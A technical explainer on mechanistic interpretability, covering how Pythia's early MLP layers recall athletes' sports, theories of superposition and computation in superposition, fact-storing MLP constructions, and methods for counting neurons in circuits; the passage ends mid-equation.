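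Once its attention pattern is fixed, a head applies a linear map to its input. Combining this head's map with the model's final matrix gives three directions in the residual stream, one for each sport. The team could therefore read a prediction from the residual stream at the athlete's name, without training a classifier or running the rest of the model. They then applied this read-out at earlier layers and removed whatever didn't seem necessary for recalling the sport.

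| What remains of the model | Correct sport (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 100 |
| Everything before layer 16 at the last name token, then the linear read-out | 98 |
| The same, with the read-out after layer 6 | about 90 |
| Also without the text before the name, and without attention from layer 2 onwards | 85 |
| Also without MLP layer 1 | 81 |

The whole model scores 100 because the team selected only athletes whose sport it identified correctly. Guessing would score about 33. The last two rows rise to 94 and 90 when the read-out is after layer 15 instead of layer 6.

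The attention in layers 0 and 1 has to stay because it brings the earlier tokens of the name to its last token, and removing either layer's attention had a catastrophic effect. The choice of layer 6 as the end point is more flexible, since accuracy rose fairly steadily with each added layer and the team could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15. They chose layer 6 because the gains shrink after about layer 5, and they think the later MLP layers mainly strengthen the representation of a sport already identified in the early ones.

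At the end of the prompt, the MLP layers seem to favour sports as a category and contribute little that is specific to the athlete. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a companion study of the same kind of prompt, looked at which tokens these layers favour directly. For Michael Jordan, the top tokens included the beginning of "wrestling", "squash" and "skiing", but not basketball.

For athletes with a two-token name, the team could also simplify the input, which is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The remaining stack of five MLP layers (2 to 6), which they call the effective model, takes this sum and returns a sport. It is right for 86 per cent of the two-token names, a different set from the one in the table.

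### Why a name needs an AND

A sum of two name vectors is an awkward starting point for recalling facts. Suppose a model scored each name for basketball with a linear function. The score would then be one number for the first name plus another for the surname, and it would follow that

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Both sides add up the same four numbers. Jordan and Duncan both played basketball, so if each scores 1, the two swapped names also total 2, and at least one of them must score 1 or more. A linear function therefore can't separate the two real players from both made-up names.

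The model needs a logical AND, which is true only when both parts are true. A single neuron can compute one:

h = ReLU(m + j − 1)

Here m is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and j is 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for any other name. Pythia's neurons use GELU, which is close enough to ReLU for this to work reasonably well.

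### Two hypotheses

The team called their simplest hypothesis single-step detokenisation, "detokenisation" being the step from separate tokens to one concept. A separate AND neuron for every athlete would involve no superposition at all, so in their version each neuron covers several athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron that covers Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would compute

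(Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan)

and add the facts about both men to the stream whenever it fires. This is noisy. The neuron also fires on "Tim Jordan", and on "Michael Jordan" it adds Tim Duncan's facts too. But the other neurons that fire on "Michael Jordan" cover other sets of athletes. Their outputs agree on Jordan's facts, and the rest largely cancels out.

This would be a simple explanation for a diffuse effect, with many neurons each making a small, independent contribution. It also makes three testable predictions. No layer among the five should rely on what another has computed. The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete, because they respond to the athlete's name. And the neurons that write the sport into the stream should be the ones that compute the AND.

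Under the other hypothesis, hash and lookup, early layers turn the sum of names into a code that is nearly perpendicular to the code of every other name, even one that shares a token with it. (A hash function in computing similarly turns its input into an output that looks random.) Later layers then map the codes to facts. After hashing, "Michael Duncan" no longer resembles Michael Jordan or Tim Duncan, so a neuron can respond to both players without responding to "Michael Duncan".

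On this account, different facts about a person may well use different neurons. The sport should be unreadable in the hashing layers and then appear abruptly. The hashing layers should also process the names of real athletes and made-up names in the same way, because those layers don't yet hold any facts. The team deliberately stated both hypotheses in a strong form and didn't expect either to be exactly true.

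### Testing the single-step hypothesis

In their third post, the Google DeepMind team report that they first tested the connections between the five layers. For each pair, they replaced what the later layer received from the earlier one with its average and changed nothing else. Performance dropped significantly, most of all when they cut the paths from MLP layer 2, so the layers do build on one another.

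This is weaker evidence than it looks, because layer 2 might do something trivial that later layers depend on, such as doubling the surname's vector. Cutting the path would then cause damage even if layer 2 computed nothing about the athlete.

Next came the neurons themselves. The team found nine things that the model knew about Michael Jordan, which Google DeepMind lists as follows:

- his sport, basketball
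- the state where he went to college, North Carolina
- the year the NBA drafted him, 1984
- his team, the Chicago Bulls
- the team he owned, the Charlotte Hornets
- his film, *Space Jam*
- his league, the NBA
- the year he played at the Olympics, 1992
- his number, 23

The researchers mean-ablated the neurons in layers 2 to 6 one at a time at the token "Jordan", replacing each neuron's activation with its average over the 1,500 athletes. For every neuron, they recorded how much the log probability of each of the nine answers changed. If the same neurons serve all the facts, a neuron that matters a lot for one fact should matter a lot for the others.

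The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the draft year and the Olympic year, possibly because both answers are years. This is strong evidence against neurons that deliver everything about Jordan at once, though neurons might still recognise the name and deliver a few facts each.

The test covers only one man, and it ablates neurons one at a time, which the team concedes is hard to interpret if other parts of the model compensate. It also measures each effect at the model's output, after later layers have processed the change differently for each question, so even neurons shared between facts could have different effects. Still, the simple version of the hypothesis treats neurons as independent, and if it were true, the correlations should have been high.

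The most elaborate test asked which neurons compute the AND. For this, the team used a measure called non-linear excess. If A means that the first name is Michael and B that the surname is Jordan, the excess of a neuron is

E(A and B) − E(B without A) − E(A without B) + E(neither)

where E is the neuron's average activation on names of that kind. Three simple cases show how it works:

| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Excess |
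|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts matching names (linear) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An AND gives a positive excess, but the neuron may only be passing on an AND computed in an earlier layer. The team therefore measured the excess before and after the GELU. The AND neuron above, ReLU(m + j − 1), has the values 1, 0, 0 and −1 before its nonlinearity, so its excess there is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. Afterwards the excess is 1, so the neuron computes the AND itself. If an earlier layer had computed the AND, the excess would be 1 both before and after.

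The team used about 100 first names and 100 surnames, which gave about 10,000 combinations for the "neither" average, about 100 for each of the two middle terms, and one for the first term. For each athlete, they took the neurons whose GELU raised the excess, weighted each increase by the neuron's direct effect on head 20 in layer 16, and summed the results. They then compared this sum with the total excess that reached the sport read-out through that head.

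The median ratio was about 23 per cent. Under the single-step hypothesis, it would be near 100 per cent. For a typical athlete, the neurons that directly write the sport created less than a quarter of the signal that depends on the full name. Most of that signal came from ANDs computed earlier.

The team warns against relying too heavily on the 23 per cent figure, since it is a difference of differences of differences and involved many subjective choices. For example, they treated a negative excess before the GELU as zero, although the model may use the slightly negative part of the GELU curve to compute an AND. When they tried to allow for this, the figure was still far below 100 per cent. The 23 per cent is also consistent with some neurons working in a single step.

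### Testing hash and lookup

The team quickly ruled out pure hashing by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read the sport from the residual stream, on 80 per cent of the names and testing them on the rest. Before layer 2, a probe already got about 50 per cent right, probably because some names occur mainly in one sport. Pure hashing would have kept accuracy low until the lookup began, but accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, although it jumped clearly between layers 4 and 5.

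The early layers also distinguish real athletes from made-up combinations of their names. These layers' outputs were larger for the real athletes, even in MLP layer 1, which the effective model doesn't need to find the sport.

A third result was more favourable. Hashing should destroy the pattern in which the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan add up to the same thing as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. To test this, the team averaged a layer's outputs for two real athletes, did the same for the two swapped names, and measured the distance between the averages. They divided this by the distance they got using unrelated names instead of the swapped ones. A ratio of 0 means the layer preserves the pattern, and 1 means the swapped names are no closer to the athletes than unrelated names are.

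The ratio was between 0.6 and 0.7 for most MLP layers. Any nonlinear layer breaks the pattern somewhat, but layers with randomly shuffled weights reached only 0.2 to 0.4. Training therefore seems to have made these layers better at separating names that share tokens. In the residual stream, which also keeps the original sum, the ratio rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to about 0.5 after layer 6.

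Only a partial version survives, in which early layers mostly separate names but also begin to find the sport, and later layers mostly find the sport. The team favours this version but calls it "extremely hard to falsify". Almost any gradual improvement over five layers would fit it.

### The baseball neuron

One neuron, L5N6045 (number 6045 in layer 5), had a clear role. It activates more for baseball players than for other athletes. Given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, it is more active for the baseball player 89.3 per cent of the time (its ROC AUC), compared with 50 per cent for a neuron that couldn't tell them apart. Its output favours baseball and works against football through head 20 in layer 16.

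Ablating this neuron alone in the full model raised the loss on baseball players, which is the average negative log probability of the right answer, from 0.167 to 0.284 under mean ablation and to 0.559 under zero ablation, an increase more than three times as large. The geometric mean probability of the right answer fell from about 85 per cent to 75 per cent under mean ablation and 57 per cent under zero ablation. These are large effects for one neuron out of some 50,000.

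But L5N6045 looks polysemantic, although the team didn't examine this in detail. Outside the athlete prompts, it was active in news text about baseball and sometimes other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

The neuron also doesn't identify baseball players by itself. Its input weights partly align with its output vector (cosine similarity 0.456), so it partly amplifies a baseball signal already in the stream. But it does more than amplify, since its ROC AUC fell only from 88.7 to 83 per cent when the team removed its output direction and two other baseball directions from its input weights.

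They also tried to show that the neuron uses information about individual players. They removed from each athlete's residual stream every component that the other 1,500 or so athletes' streams could account for, and the neuron still had a ROC AUC of about 60 per cent. They first took this as evidence of lookup, but later realised that it also fits amplification. If each baseball player's vector is a shared baseball direction plus a lot of noise, subtracting what other noisy vectors can account for may leave some of the shared direction behind.

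The neuron shows that a computation spread over many neurons can still include one with a large effect. But the neuron represents a category with hundreds of members, and nobody found a comparable one for Michael Jordan.

### Is there anything to find?

The Google DeepMind researchers argue in their fourth post that the task itself may explain the failure. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help you guess Donovan Mitchell's team. In pure memorisation, rules learned from some examples don't help with new ones, so a network has no useful intermediate step to compute.

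The study distinguishes microfeatures, which pick out one example ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("the first name is George"). An image classifier can use macrofeatures such as edges, and a researcher can hope to find neurons that detect them. A network that memorises which sport each athlete plays has macrofeatures too, but they don't determine the sport. For example, half the athletes named George may play baseball and half football.

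One can always describe a neuron by listing its activation for every athlete. A neuron that gives 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge is

3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

and the network's output is a sum of such lists. During training, the network finds lists that add up to the right sport for each athlete. In a network that has learned a general rule, some lists will have a shorter description, such as "detects a vertical edge". The team contends that in pure memorisation the lists are the only description there is.

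They looked for counterexamples in small networks trained to map pairs of integers to random labels, a task for which they could generate unlimited data. These networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia. According to a reader who corresponded with them, they left the experiments out of the posts because the results were all negative.

The argument is persuasive for pure memorisation, but recalling an athlete's sport isn't purely memorisation. A probe can predict the sport better than chance from the name tokens alone, and names also hint at a person's background. The team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb" and accepts that these rules could have interpretable parts.

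Memorisation also doesn't explain why so many neurons are involved. A network with one neuron per athlete would have memorised its facts too, but every neuron would be easy to understand. The team thinks this design is unlikely because it wastes neurons, which is the usual capacity argument for superposition. The sports experiments don't test that argument. The team chose the task because they expected superposition, then studied what sort of computation the superposition involved.

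Nanda and colleagues point out another weakness in their study, which covered only 1,500 facts in five layers of about 10,000 neurons each, or more than 30 neurons per fact. With so few facts, many different accounts of what each neuron does would fit the data equally well. They expect the model to know more than 50,000 facts in all, and the neurons that looked messy on sports may have had other functions.

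### Multi-token embeddings

Nanda and colleagues advised researchers to stop trying to explain the early layers and to study what they produce. A language model starts by looking up a vector for each token in a table, and nobody tries to explain a mechanism inside that table. The team suggests treating the early layers the same way, as a table of "multi-token embeddings" for names and other expressions that span several tokens. The entry for "Michael Jordan" would contain his sport, team and other attributes, each along a direction that later layers can read.

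If this is right, early layers should depend mostly on nearby text. The experiments with names had already suggested this, since removing the rest of the prompt reduced accuracy only slightly. For a broader test, the team took ordinary text, removed all but the last few tokens before a given position, and compared the residual stream there with the stream for the full text. At layer 0, their cosine similarity was above 0.9 but often below 0.95, and it declined gradually over the following layers. Similarity was lowest on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". This suggests that early layers specialise in local text but don't process it exclusively.

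For patching, the suggestion means working with directions in the residual stream rather than single neurons. This leaves the table unexplained. Nanda and colleagues accept this because they expect most of the computation that matters for a model's behaviour to happen in later layers. They also regard their failure as evidence against the ambition of reverse-engineering a whole model.

### What happened next

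About a year after the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and favoured other approaches, such as transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a wider and more interpretable substitute. Nanda admitted to bias but still trusted the circuit analysis more than most studies of factual recall, and had seen little work that built on it.

AutoCircuit, a software library for studying circuits, includes the sports circuit so that others can reproduce the probing results. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) repeated the layer-by-layer probing on three larger models. Probes for the sport improved sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, much as in Pythia. Unlike in Pythia, attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the residual stream represented the sport. They didn't test individual neurons.

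Researchers tested whether the early MLP layers hold the facts by training models to forget which athletes play basketball while changing only selected weights. When they changed the early MLP layers, the models almost never answered the usual prompt correctly and got only 11.0 per cent of multiple-choice questions right. When they instead changed the parts that attribution patching had picked out, the models failed the usual prompt completely but still got 76.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, so the knowledge was still there.

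In all three models, attribution patching gave later MLP layers higher scores than the layers that look up the sport. Guo and colleagues suspect that output-based methods tend to pick out the parts that turn a fact into an answer and miss the more diffuse lookup. If so, ranking neurons by their effect on the answer may lead researchers away from the neurons that hold the fact.

Christensen and Smith (2025) looked for units other than neurons. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, they split the weight matrices of GPT-2 small into rank-1 matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. They trained the split so that as few of these pieces as possible were needed for a given prompt. They used two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. In the first MLP layer, two pieces were active only for Bryant's name and one only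 for "Woods". Suppressing them made the model much less likely to predict the right sport and had little effect on other facts.

A rank-1 piece of the matrix W_up can feed many neurons at once, so a compact mechanism that this method identifies as one unit could appear as hundreds of small effects when neurons are patched individually. But two sentences are very little evidence for this explanation, and the pieces may only help the model recognise the name. Christensen and Smith note that after the edit the model still named Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf. That doesn't rule out name recognition, because the prompt doesn't contain the token "Woods", so a piece that responds to that token would have had no effect.

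A group at Stanford has tried building the mechanism instead of looking for it. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, constructed MLP layers that store a chosen set of facts, and showed that a transformer can learn to use such a layer so cleanly that swapping in another one changes its facts without retraining. A later construction, described in Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), needs a number of weights W that grows with the number of facts F as

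W = Θ(F log F)

which is only slightly faster than in proportion to the facts. Its capacity is within a factor of 6 to 10 of what ordinary training achieves. These layers show that an MLP can store facts efficiently by a method that people fully understand. Whether Pythia's early layers use anything like it is still unknown, and the remaining gap in capacity suggests that training finds something the constructions lack.

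## How would superposition spread one effect over hundreds of neurons?

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Later layers can still tell the features apart if each one activates its own combination of neurons. The effect of patching should be diffuse only if these combinations are large, because each neuron then carries a small share of any one feature, and patching neurons one at a time gives many tiny effects. There are good theoretical reasons for a network to use several neurons per feature, but the proposed numbers range from two to the whole layer.

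### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can store two features, x₁ and x₂, each either on (1) or off (0), in a single number h. The network gives them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless both features are on, in which case h is 0 and both are read as off.

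The benefit of storing both features depends on how rare they are. If each is on in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, a network that stores only the first feature gets the second wrong on 1 input in 100. A network that stores both fails only when both are on, which is 1 input in 10,000. If each feature were on half the time, the advantage would disappear, because both would be on in a quarter of inputs and the network would misread both each time.

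With many features, each has a direction W_i, an importance I_i and an adjustable offset b_i. When the features occur one at a time at full strength, the network's error is

Σ I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the cost of interference between them. Without the ReLU, every overlap would cost something, and it would never pay to represent more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU makes negative overlaps free, and a slightly negative offset also removes small positive ones.

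*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the same toy model and defines the start of superposition by comparing the number of represented features with the number of dimensions. The definition therefore doesn't depend on how many neurons a feature uses.

The hidden layer in this model has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates aren't neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five hidden neurons. When the features were on at least half the time, each represented feature had a neuron to itself. When they were on 4 per cent of the time or less, each feature used a pair of neurons, and five neurons make ten pairs. This is superposition, but patching one neuron at a time would still find large effects.

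Another of their networks had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could compute only 20 exactly. When features were very rare, every neuron became highly polysemantic. When they were somewhat more common, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few others. Patching such a neuron would clearly affect its main feature, even though the network as a whole uses superposition.

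### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

MLP layers also have to compute new features from old ones, such as "Michael Jordan" from "Michael" and "Jordan". Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a task of this kind that they call universal AND. The input is m on/off features, only a few of which are on at once, and the layer must compute the AND of every pair. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs would need 499,500 neurons. Their construction needs far fewer:

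1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron then fires whenever at least two inputs in its subset are on.
2. To read the AND of inputs A and B, average the activations of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.
3. If A and B are both on, all of these neurons fire, and the average is at least 1. If only A is on, a neuron in the group fires only if its subset happens to include some other active input. Few do, so the average stays near 0.

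No single neuron is reliable, because each fires for any pair in its subset. Their average is reliable because their false alarms come from different pairs. A network can therefore benefit from using many neurons for one feature, even when two would be enough to give it a distinct label.

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number grows as √m, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a deep network that carries out many successive steps, their construction needs roughly m^(2/3) neurons per layer, because errors build up and extra layers have to remove them.

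These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Another theorem makes the construction seem less unusual by showing that every AND can also be read off a wide enough layer with random weights. That result also weakens some evidence for superposition, because a researcher may find a combination of neurons that detects a feature even though the model never uses it.

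Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how far such compression can go. They asked for a network that can compute any chosen list of M ANDs, depending on its weights. There are so many possible lists that specifying one takes on the order of M log M bits. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of

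√(M log M)

They also constructed a network that comes close to this limit, with on the order of √M · log M neurons. The limit implies that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 10,000 neurons, n²/log₂ n is about 7.5 million, but this is not an exact count because the theorem leaves out a constant factor. Storing features without computing them takes exponentially fewer neurons.

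Universal AND seems to beat this limit because it is an easier task. The layer always computes the AND of every pair of inputs, and Hänni and colleagues don't count the weights needed to read off the answers. Adler and Shavit require the outputs to be in superposition, ready for the next layer.

Adler and Shavit's basic construction gives each output feature a code, a random set of neurons. Both inputs feed every neuron in the code, so all the neurons compute the same AND in parallel. A later step averages over the code, and a threshold removes the remaining interference. Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Their proofs cover on/off features, and the resources their construction needs grow exponentially with the number of features on at once.

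### An example with 10,000 neurons

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and represents 50,000 features, each on 400 neurons chosen at random, with equal strength on each. On average, each neuron then serves 2,000 features, and two features share

400 × 400 / 10,000 = 16 neurons

A later layer can detect a feature by averaging its 400 neurons. The feature adds 1 to this average when it is on. Almost every other feature shares about 16 of those neurons, so each one that is on adds about 16/400, or 0.04. A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the right answer as long as no more than about a dozen other features are on. If each feature used only one neuron, it would share that neuron with four others on average, and no threshold could tell the five apart.

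If switching the feature on raises the logit difference by 2.0, and the 400 neurons contribute equally and their effects add, each neuron contributes 0.005. Patching any ten of them together then recovers 2.5 per cent of the effect.

Ablating one neuron slightly weakens every active feature that uses it. If 20 features are active and each has a 4 per cent chance of using a given neuron, ablating that neuron weakens 0.8 of them on average, each by 1/400 of its strength. Other prompts activate other features, so across prompts the same ablation can weaken any of the 2,000 features that use the neuron, each by the same small fraction.

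Let the feature direction u be a vector with equal entries for the feature's 400 neurons and zeros elsewhere. Changing the hidden activation from h to h + a·u, with a suitable number a, shifts all 400 neurons by the same amount and produces the full effect of 2.0. Zeroing the 400 neurons would also remove the feature, but it would weaken every other active feature by about 4 per cent. Patching along u is difficult in practice because nobody knows u in advance.

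Swapping one subject for another spreads the effect further. If the clean prompt activates the feature for the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted prompt activates the one for the Colosseum, the 16 neurons the features share don't change, but the other 768 do. An effect of 2.0 spread evenly over those 768 would be about 0.0026 per neuron.

The 2.5 per cent figure assumes equal strengths. If the strengths instead followed a normal distribution, and later layers read each neuron in proportion to its strength, a neuron's effect would grow with the square of its strength, because a stronger neuron both moves more and has more influence per unit of movement. The best ten neurons would then carry about 17 per cent of the effect, and the effective number of neurons would fall from 400 to about 133. The effect would still be diffuse, but a researcher would see some neurons with effects well above the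 rest.

Thresholds can instead hide the neurons' effects altogether. Ablating one of the 400 lowers the reading from 1 to 0.9975. If the next layer treats everything above 0.5 as "on", its output doesn't change, so each neuron's measured effect is zero rather than 0.005. Hänni and colleagues expect networks that compute in superposition to correct small errors similarly. They cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which small changes to activations barely affected the output, but call this weak evidence.

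In Adler and Shavit's basic construction, the number of neurons in a code grows as log m, where m is the number of inputs. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, the number of neurons that one averages to read an AND grows as log⁴ m. For 10,000 inputs, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors, these come to about 9 and 7,200 neurons. Hundreds of neurons per feature would fall between the two, but neither theorem predicts 400, or any other number, for a real model.

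### Why facts are good candidates

Superposition works best for features that are numerous, rare and seldom on together, such as facts about particular people and places. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store facts about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned far less than once in a million tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* notes that only one phrase of a given length can end at a given token, so features for different phrases of that length, including names, are never on together.

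We can calculate how much a layer gains by sharing neurons between facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) treats a set of facts as a table that gives one answer for each subject. An MLP stores the table if, for every subject, its output scores higher with the right answer than with any other. With K subjects and V possible answers, there are V^K possible tables, so a network that can store any of them needs at least K log₂ V bits.

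A simple construction with one neuron per fact needs K neurons and on the order of d·K weights, where d is the width of the residual stream. If the answers' vectors are well separated, Dugan and colleagues' construction needs on the order of K log V weights, and therefore about (K log V)/d neurons. For 100,000 subjects, 100,000 answers and the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is about 2,200 neurons instead of 100,000, again ignoring constant factors.

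The saving comes from the hidden layer turning each subject into a short code of roughly log V numbers, which a matrix expands into a full output vector. Dugan and colleagues explain that so few numbers are enough because the output only has to be close enough to the right answer for that answer to score highest. Each number in the code is a sum over many neurons, and no neuron holds an answer alone. In their tests, MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about one-twentieth as many parameters as the construction to store the same facts.

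Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a construction in which one can see exactly how each neuron contributes. It uses a gated layer without the Swish curve, with random input weights. If k_i is the vector for subject i, and A_r and G_r are the two sets of input weights of neuron r, the neuron's activation is

φ_r(i) = (A_r · k_i)(G_r · k_i)

The neuron's output vector is the sum of φ_r(i)·a_i over all facts, where a_i is the vector for the answer to fact i. Every neuron thus holds a little of every fact. When subject i comes in, neuron r contributes φ_r(i)² times the right answer, plus some cross-talk from the other facts. The squares are all positive, so the right answer builds up across the layer, while the cross-talk mostly cancels. With suitably random vectors for subjects and answers, the right answer beats every other by at least

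1 − C·√(F log F / (n·d))

where F is the number of facts, n is the number of neurons and C is a constant.

The formula implies that the cross-talk within a single neuron is typically about √(2F/d) times as large as the neuron's contribution to the right answer, and as likely to hurt as to help. With 100,000 facts and 768 dimensions, that is 16 times as large. Over 10,000 neurons, the total contribution to the right answer is 10,000 times that of one neuron, while the typical cross-talk grows only by the square root, 100 times. In total, the right answer is therefore about six times as strong as the typical cross-talk. Patching this layer neuron by neuron would give thousands of small effects in both directions, and the top of the ranking would mostly reflect chance cross-talk. The assumption of 400 equal contributions may therefore be too optimistic for a layer that is nearly full.

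Garcia and colleagues also use capacity to argue against the idea that individual neurons store facts. Experiments by other groups found that the number of parameters a trained language model needs grows with the number of facts at close to the best possible rate, which one neuron per fact can't achieve. This is a better argument for superposition than a diffuse patching result because it directly concerns the number of facts. But it doesn't show how many neurons any particular fact uses. Garcia and colleagues analyze constructed MLPs in single-layer transformers and leave pretrained models to future work.

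### Signs of superposition in real models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* presented what the researchers believed was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model. They trained sparse probes, which can each read only a few neurons, on seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment, they took 21 compound words, such as "social security", and looked for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either word when it is paired with a different one.

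The probes found many neurons that did this almost perfectly on the test phrases. On ordinary text, the same neurons also fired for a wide variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" but also to part of "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those 20 activations would have mistaken it for a German neuron.

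For "social security", the researchers picked three such neurons in the same layer. Each fired for the phrase but could fire even more strongly for other text. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Summing works for the same reason as averaging in universal AND, since all three neurons fire for the phrase but their false alarms occur on different text.

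The example involves three neurons rather than hundreds, and it shows only that they carry the information. The researchers didn't ablate them to see whether the model's predictions about social security changed. Hänni and colleagues' theorem about random weights shows why such a test matters.

The weights gave broader evidence of superposition. In toy models, neurons in superposition tend to have large input weights and large negative biases, which keep them inactive unless the right combination of inputs is present. The researchers multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias and found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers, which fits the idea that early layers combine tokens into phrases. But a neuron dedicated to a single phrase would also need a negative bias, as the AND neuron ReLU(m + j − 1) does, so the pattern may reflect the detection of combinations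 rather than superposition.

The same study found apparent exceptions, mostly in the middle layers, where some neurons seemed to respond to a single feature, such as French text or Go code. Ablating the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent, but ablating one such neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2 per cent. A feature that is active throughout whole documents is poorly suited to superposition because it would interfere with everything else in the text.

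### Spread without a shortage of neurons

A network may spread a feature over many neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found this in small networks trained on universal AND.

The networks had 100 inputs, and so 4,950 pairs to compute, and usually three inputs were on at a time. In the standard version, with 1,000 neurons, every neuron received every input, with a weight close to one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, and contributed to every output. Training didn't find the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues here.

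For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to which of the two weights they give each input. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, their activations are:

| Inputs that are on | Both weights 0.1 (A) | 0.1 and −0.25 (B) | −0.25 and 0.1 (C) | Both weights −0.25 (D) | 4 × (A + D − B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
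| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND of the two inputs. Each group contains many neurons, and averaging over them reduces the noise from the other inputs. The table also shows that zero ablation can miss neurons that the computation needs. When both inputs are on, groups B, C and D are already at zero, so ablating them changes nothing. But without B and C, the layer would wrongly indicate that both inputs are on when only one is.

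Newgas then gave the network as many neurons as there were pairs. The network could have solved the task exactly with one neuron per AND, but it still learned the dense solution and used the extra neurons to spread each computation more widely. A shortage of neurons can't explain this spread, so spread alone isn't enough to infer superposition. The result doesn't show that language models do the same, because Newgas penalised large weights during training and placed no limit on the size of the read-out, both of which may favour dense solutions.

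A feature made up of simpler features can also look as if it is in superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of a probe that needs several neurons to detect athletes. Each neuron may be polysemantic, or each may detect only players of one sport. The paper suggests checking which neurons fire together, since in the second case a footballer should activate only the football neuron. The check fails when a feature requires several others to be present at once. A model could represent living female footballers with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing football. All three would fire together for such a player, just as they would if the feature were in superposition.

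## How many neurons does it take to reproduce a behaviour, and how far does the count depend on the method?

Published counts for one grammar task range from about 200 units to about 50,000. The models differ, but much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as a neuron and how they ranked the candidates. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 MLP neurons to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour, far fewer than earlier work had suggested.

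### How researchers count

The task is subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". In some prompts, such as "The athlete that the managers like", other words separate the subject from its verb, and the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Each prompt has a partner that differs only in whether one noun is singular or plural, so the pairs are well suited to patching.

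Patching neurons one at a time doesn't show how many of them are enough, because their effects may overlap or depend on each other. Researchers therefore score all the units, keep the k highest, set every other unit to its average over the dataset, and measure how much of the logit difference survives. If m is the average logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

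where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.0 for the whole model, 0.2 with everything ablated and 2.3 for the circuit alone, so the circuit's faithfulness is 2.1/2.8, or 0.75. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0.

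This procedure finds enough units to reproduce the behaviour, but a smaller set might do as well. A ranking that puts useless units ahead of useful ones makes the circuit larger, so a high count may reflect a poor ranking.

### A hundred features or 1,500 neurons

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They wanted to replace neurons with units that people could understand, so they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the model's activations. An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features:

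x = Σ f_i · d_i + b + ε

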